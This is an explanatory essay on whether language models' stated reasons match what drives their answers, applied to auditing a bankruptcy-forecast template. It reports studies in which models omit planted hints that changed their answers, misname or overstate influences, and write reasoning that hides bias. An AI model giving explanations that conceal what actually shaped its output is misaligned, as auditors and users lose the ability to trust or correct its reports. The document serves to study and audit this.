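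About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. But when Morris and colleagues excluded such people, the averages fell only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were much less accurate about how they had combined the attributes, such as whether they had weighed them all or used a shortcut.

In earlier research, the weights people said they gave to different factors partly matched the weights their decisions implied. According to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, correlations between the two are typically between 0.40 and 0.70.

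The weights implied by professionals' decisions can also differ from what a form would suggest. *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* reports that judges in two courts largely based bail decisions on what the police, the prosecution and earlier judges had decided. A model based on due process predicted their decisions less well. The abstract doesn't report what reasons the judges gave, but a form listing the legal criteria for bail could easily have hidden this pattern.

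*Simply criminal* asked burglars how they judge whether a house is occupied. Most burglars correctly named the cue that best explained their own judgments, and the most important cue overall was a vehicle outside. Descriptions in their own words matched their judgments better than their ratings of the cues did, which is a small reason for caution about templates that require a weight in every field.

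### Do models name the reasons their choices imply?

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, ran a similar comparison on models. In one version, a model chose between two drugs with low, medium or high efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, then named the attribute that had mattered most. From 400 such problems, the researchers estimated the weights that the model's choices implied:

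$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

Here $p$ is the probability of choosing the first drug, $d_f$ is how many levels better it is on attribute $f$, and $\beta_f$ is the weight of that attribute. Suppose the weights are 1.0 for safety and 0.8 for efficacy, and the first drug is one level better on safety and two levels better on efficacy. Safety contributes 1.0 and efficacy 1.6, so efficacy affected this choice more, even though safety has the larger weight.

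The equation correctly predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on new problems, but the models named the attribute it identified in only 61.0% of cases. Mismatches were more common when two attributes contributed almost equally (42% of cases) than when one clearly contributed the most (11%).

Freedman and Toni took 314 mismatches and deleted one attribute at a time from the question to see which had more effect on the model's choice. Deleting the equation's attribute changed the choice in 59% of cases, while deleting the one named in the model's output changed it in 36%. So the named attribute often mattered, but usually less than the equation's.

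They also tested a close equivalent of a template with mechanical aggregation. In a new conversation, the model scored how decisive each attribute was, and a program added up the scores for and against each option. The highest-scoring attribute matched the equation 61.3% of the time, no better than asking the model. The fields of such a form fully explain its total, but they don't reliably show why the same model chooses as it does when asked directly.

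The models were fairly small, and thinking helped most of them. For choices between software, it raised GPT-5-mini's match rate from 62% to 77%.

A model can also overstate an influence. In a study of credit decisions, *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports that Claude labelled the influence of an applicant's foreign-worker status "HIGH" in 56.8% of cases. This attribute made up only 3% to 15% of the total weight fitted to Claude's decisions. An auditor who relied on the labels would suspect much more discrimination than the decisions showed.

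Models do seem able to report the weights behind their choices with some accuracy. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices according to particular weights, then asked them what weights they had used. The reported weights correlated with the real ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without this training, the same models had to rely on general knowledge, like the observers in the human studies, and the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. Examples of accurate reports further improved the trained models' answers.

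### Planting a hint

Estimating weights takes hundreds of similar decisions, and an analyst may have only one forecast. A simpler test is to add a detail to the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023. In one version, the user suggested a wrong answer, and in another, the right answer to every example in the prompt was A. According to Radhakrishnan and colleagues' summary of the work, models also wrote reasoning that justified answers biased against certain demographic groups, without mentioning the bias.

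The usual score is how often the explanation credits the hint, counting only questions where the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied this test to the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, they found scores as low as 25% for some types of hint.

*Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier research which found that faithfulness rates like these depend on the task and on how the reasoning is structured, as well as on the model. It also cites a study that found three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, substantially more faithful than ordinary models. But that study used only MMLU exam questions and only one kind of hint, which relies on a model's tendency to agree with the user.

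Newer models can still fail to mention what changed their answers. Luo and colleagues tested two small open models with casual remarks such as "I pondered upon this and ended up with B". When a remark changed the answer, Qwen3.5-9B credited the remark 22.5% of the time and Gemma 4 12B did so 12.0% of the time. When the prompt told the models to ignore the user's opinion, these rates fell to 1.9% and zero, respectively, among answers that still changed. A model told not to use a piece of information may therefore be less likely to mention that information when it does use it.

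The Halden analyst could run her template with and without a sentence saying that the bank's chief economist expects a bankruptcy. If the average forecast rises from 13% to 20% and no field mentions the economist, the completed template omits something that influenced the forecast. If the forecast doesn't move, she has ruled out only this one influence.

### Altering a step

Another test changes the reasoning instead of the question. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut off models' reasoning partway through or inserted mistakes into it, and the final answers often stayed the same. This suggests the reasoning had little effect on the answer, though a model might also have noticed the mistake or known the answer anyway. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) combines this method with measurements of the model's internal states, partly to separate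 real failures of reasoning from superficial changes in the output.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used both kinds of test to find out whether subquestions make reasoning more faithful. Their study is the strongest early evidence for answering subquestions separately. One question was whether Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. The model first listed subquestions: what kind of animal Scooby-Doo is, how big a Great Dane is, and how big a kangaroo's pouch is. It answered each in a separate call that contained neither the original question nor the other subquestions. If a subquestion depended on an earlier answer, the model rewrote it to include that answer. Once it had enough information, the model was given the original question with all the subquestions and answers in a final call, and chose an option.

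The researchers compared this with ordinary chain of thought and with subquestions answered within one call:

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one call | Subquestions, separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, % | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake, % | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher is more faithful) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
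| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer, points | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Separate calls did best on all three measures of faithfulness, but their accuracy was about four points lower. They were still slightly more accurate than direct answers with worked examples, which were right 79.7% of the time.

When the model used subquestions within one call, inserted mistakes changed the answer much more often than with chain of thought, but the user's wrong suggestion also lowered accuracy more. The suggestion lowered the accuracy of direct answers by only 16.6 points. This suggests that a question-and-answer format does little to keep a hint out of the reasoning if the model can see the hint while it fills in the format.

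Using separate calls reduced the influence of the user's suggestion but didn't remove it, because the calls for writing the subquestions and choosing the final answer still included the suggestion. In another test, where every example had the answer A, all three methods were about equally resistant to that pattern.

The study used one model from 2023, and there seems to be little newer evidence. Luo and colleagues tested their own version of the procedure on two Qwen3.5 models and Gemma 4 12B, using 100 questions designed to reveal social biases. They measured the correlation between how much each detail in a question affected the answer and how often the explanation credited it. With separate subquestions, the correlation rose from 0.78 to 0.83 for the smaller Qwen model, from 0.73 to 0.78 for the larger one, and from 0.62 to 0.72 for Gemma. These gains are small, and the uncertainty ranges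 overlap. On a second measure, how well an explanation helps another model predict answers to altered questions, both Qwen models improved and Gemma got worse.

For the larger Qwen model, the researchers also counted hidden influences, meaning details that affected the answer much more than the explanation suggested. They found 12 with ordinary prompting, and subquestions didn't reduce the number. Luo and colleagues point out that the model sees the whole question when it chooses its subquestions, so a hidden influence can affect that choice. A template written by people avoids this particular problem because the model doesn't choose the fields. These tests measured faithfulness rather than accuracy, so they don't show whether the four-point loss in accuracy has disappeared.

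### Comparing many runs

Hints and altered steps test influences that the analyst has thought of. She can find some others by comparing repeated forecasts. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) looked for "cruxes", defined as questions on which a model's forecasts disagree and whose answers might have changed the conclusion. They then tested whether a model could name the cruxes in advance.

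GPT-5.4-nano made nine forecasts for each of 59 games in an American college basketball tournament, using a fixed collection of scouting reports. GPT-5-nano made about 30 forecasts for each of 15 events on Metaculus, running separate web searches for each forecast. A model then read the forecasts two at a time and listed the factual questions on which the two differed.

The researchers got the predictions by asking GPT-5.4-nano to read all the scouting reports for a game and name the questions on which reasonable analysts would disagree. For Metaculus, a different model, GPT-5.4, made the predictions from the question text alone.

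One of the Metaculus questions, whether the American airline Frontier would go bankrupt, closely resembles the Halden case. The model predicted a disagreement about whether Frontier would keep enough cash to avoid filing for bankruptcy. The forecasts also relied on more specific facts, such as the bankruptcy of the rival airline Spirit and Frontier's Altman Z-score, which estimates bankruptcy risk from a company's accounts.

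To compare the lists, the researchers took 25 predicted and 25 discovered cruxes for each game or event, and a program grouped those that asked about the same thing. The overlap is the share of groups that contain cruxes from both lists. As a baseline, they kept the groups but shuffled the labels "predicted" and "discovered". A group with only one crux can never contain both labels, while a group of two will contain both with probability

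$$1 - 2 \times \frac{\binom{25}{2}}{\binom{50}{2}} = 1 - \frac{600}{1225} = 0.51$$

The baseline therefore depends on how large the groups are, and differs between the two sets of forecasts:

| Forecasts | Overlap | Shuffled baseline | Cases below their own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 13.4% | 39.2% | 55 of 59 |
| Metaculus | 39.9% | 70.9% | 13 of 15 |

Shuffling shows how much the lists would overlap if both came from the same pool of questions. An overlap below that baseline means that the two lists were mostly about different things, not that the models did worse than random guessing.

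Part of the difference was specificity. In basketball, 91% of the discovered cruxes included a particular value, such as a number of turnovers, compared with 32% of the predicted ones. Asking for more specific predictions shrank the gap between overlap and baseline from 24.7 to 16.4 points, but only because the baseline fell. The overlap stayed at about 17%.

Missing information can't fully explain the result either. The model that made the Metaculus predictions hadn't seen any of the search results, but the one that made the basketball predictions had read every report. Models were also at most slightly better at predicting the cruxes of their own forecasts than those of another model's forecasts. Similarly, people's reports in the job application study were no better than observers' guesses.

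A completed template is more like a single finished forecast than a prediction, and single forecasts did better than predictions. Cruxes taken from one forecast had an overlap of 18.8% in basketball, below the baseline of 25.1%, and 48.5% on Metaculus, slightly above the baseline of 44.0%. One basketball forecast still covered only 28.6% of the cruxes that the researchers found by comparing the others. One completed Halden form would probably also miss much of what makes the forecasts vary.

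The method can't find an influence that all runs share. Suppose every Halden run puts the chance that the March loan can't be refinanced at 30%, and the runs disagree only about Christmas sales. Comparing the runs would identify sales as a crux but not the loan. Yet if refinancing were certain, the earlier calculation would give a 2% risk of bankruptcy instead of 13.4%, so the loan accounts for most of the forecast. If a model had named the loan as a crux in advance, this test would have marked that answer wrong.

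Reber and colleagues also count every crux equally, so they can't tell whether the cruxes a model failed to predict would have changed the forecasts much. Most of the models were small, and the program that matched the cruxes was checked against another model's judgments rather than people's. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because a second set of predictions changed it by about ten points on Metaculus, though it remained well above zero.

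### Auditing the Halden form

An auditor can draw some conclusions from a completed form alone, but others require running the model again:

| What the auditor finds | What she can conclude | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| A formula gives the final probability | The entries determine the number | Why the model chose those entries |
| The prose conclusion differs from the formula | The model combined the entries differently or used something else | Which of these happened |
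| An entry agrees with Halden's filings | The entry is true | Whether it affected the forecast |
| Changing an entry changes the answer | The answer depends on that entry | What else it depends on |
| An unmentioned opinion changes the answer | The form is incomplete | How many other influences are missing |

The same distinction applies to the review of AuditForecast's factors, which judged whether they were good evidence, not whether they had influenced the forecast.

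To check whether the model fitted its entries to an answer, the auditor could ask it for the refinancing risk in a new conversation that includes all the facts about the loan but never mentions bankruptcy. If the estimate is 30% there and 50% on the full form, something else in the full prompt probably raised it. She would then have to decide whether that was relevant evidence or something like the colleagues' opinion.

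If she knows that a piece of information shouldn't matter, she can remove it. Luo and colleagues automated this with a second model, which lists the details in a question, deletes those that the explanation didn't cite as reasons, and asks the question again. This cut the number of hidden influences from 12 to six for the larger Qwen model. It didn't reduce them for the smaller one, which cited different details each time it answered. The method also can't correct a form that cites details with no effect on the answer.

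All these comparisons need repeated runs, because forecasts vary even when nothing changes. Suppose the Halden forecasts typically vary by 4 percentage points (one standard deviation) from run to run. With ten runs of each version of the prompt, the difference between the averages has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{4^2}{10} + \frac{4^2}{10}} \approx 1.8 \text{ points}$$

A change of 5 points would be fairly convincing, but a change of 2 points could easily be chance.

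To test an influence that every run shares, she has to change the facts in the prompt. She could write in a test copy that Halden has already refinanced the March loan. If the forecasts stay near 13%, they don't depend much on the loan, even if every completed form lists it as the main risk.
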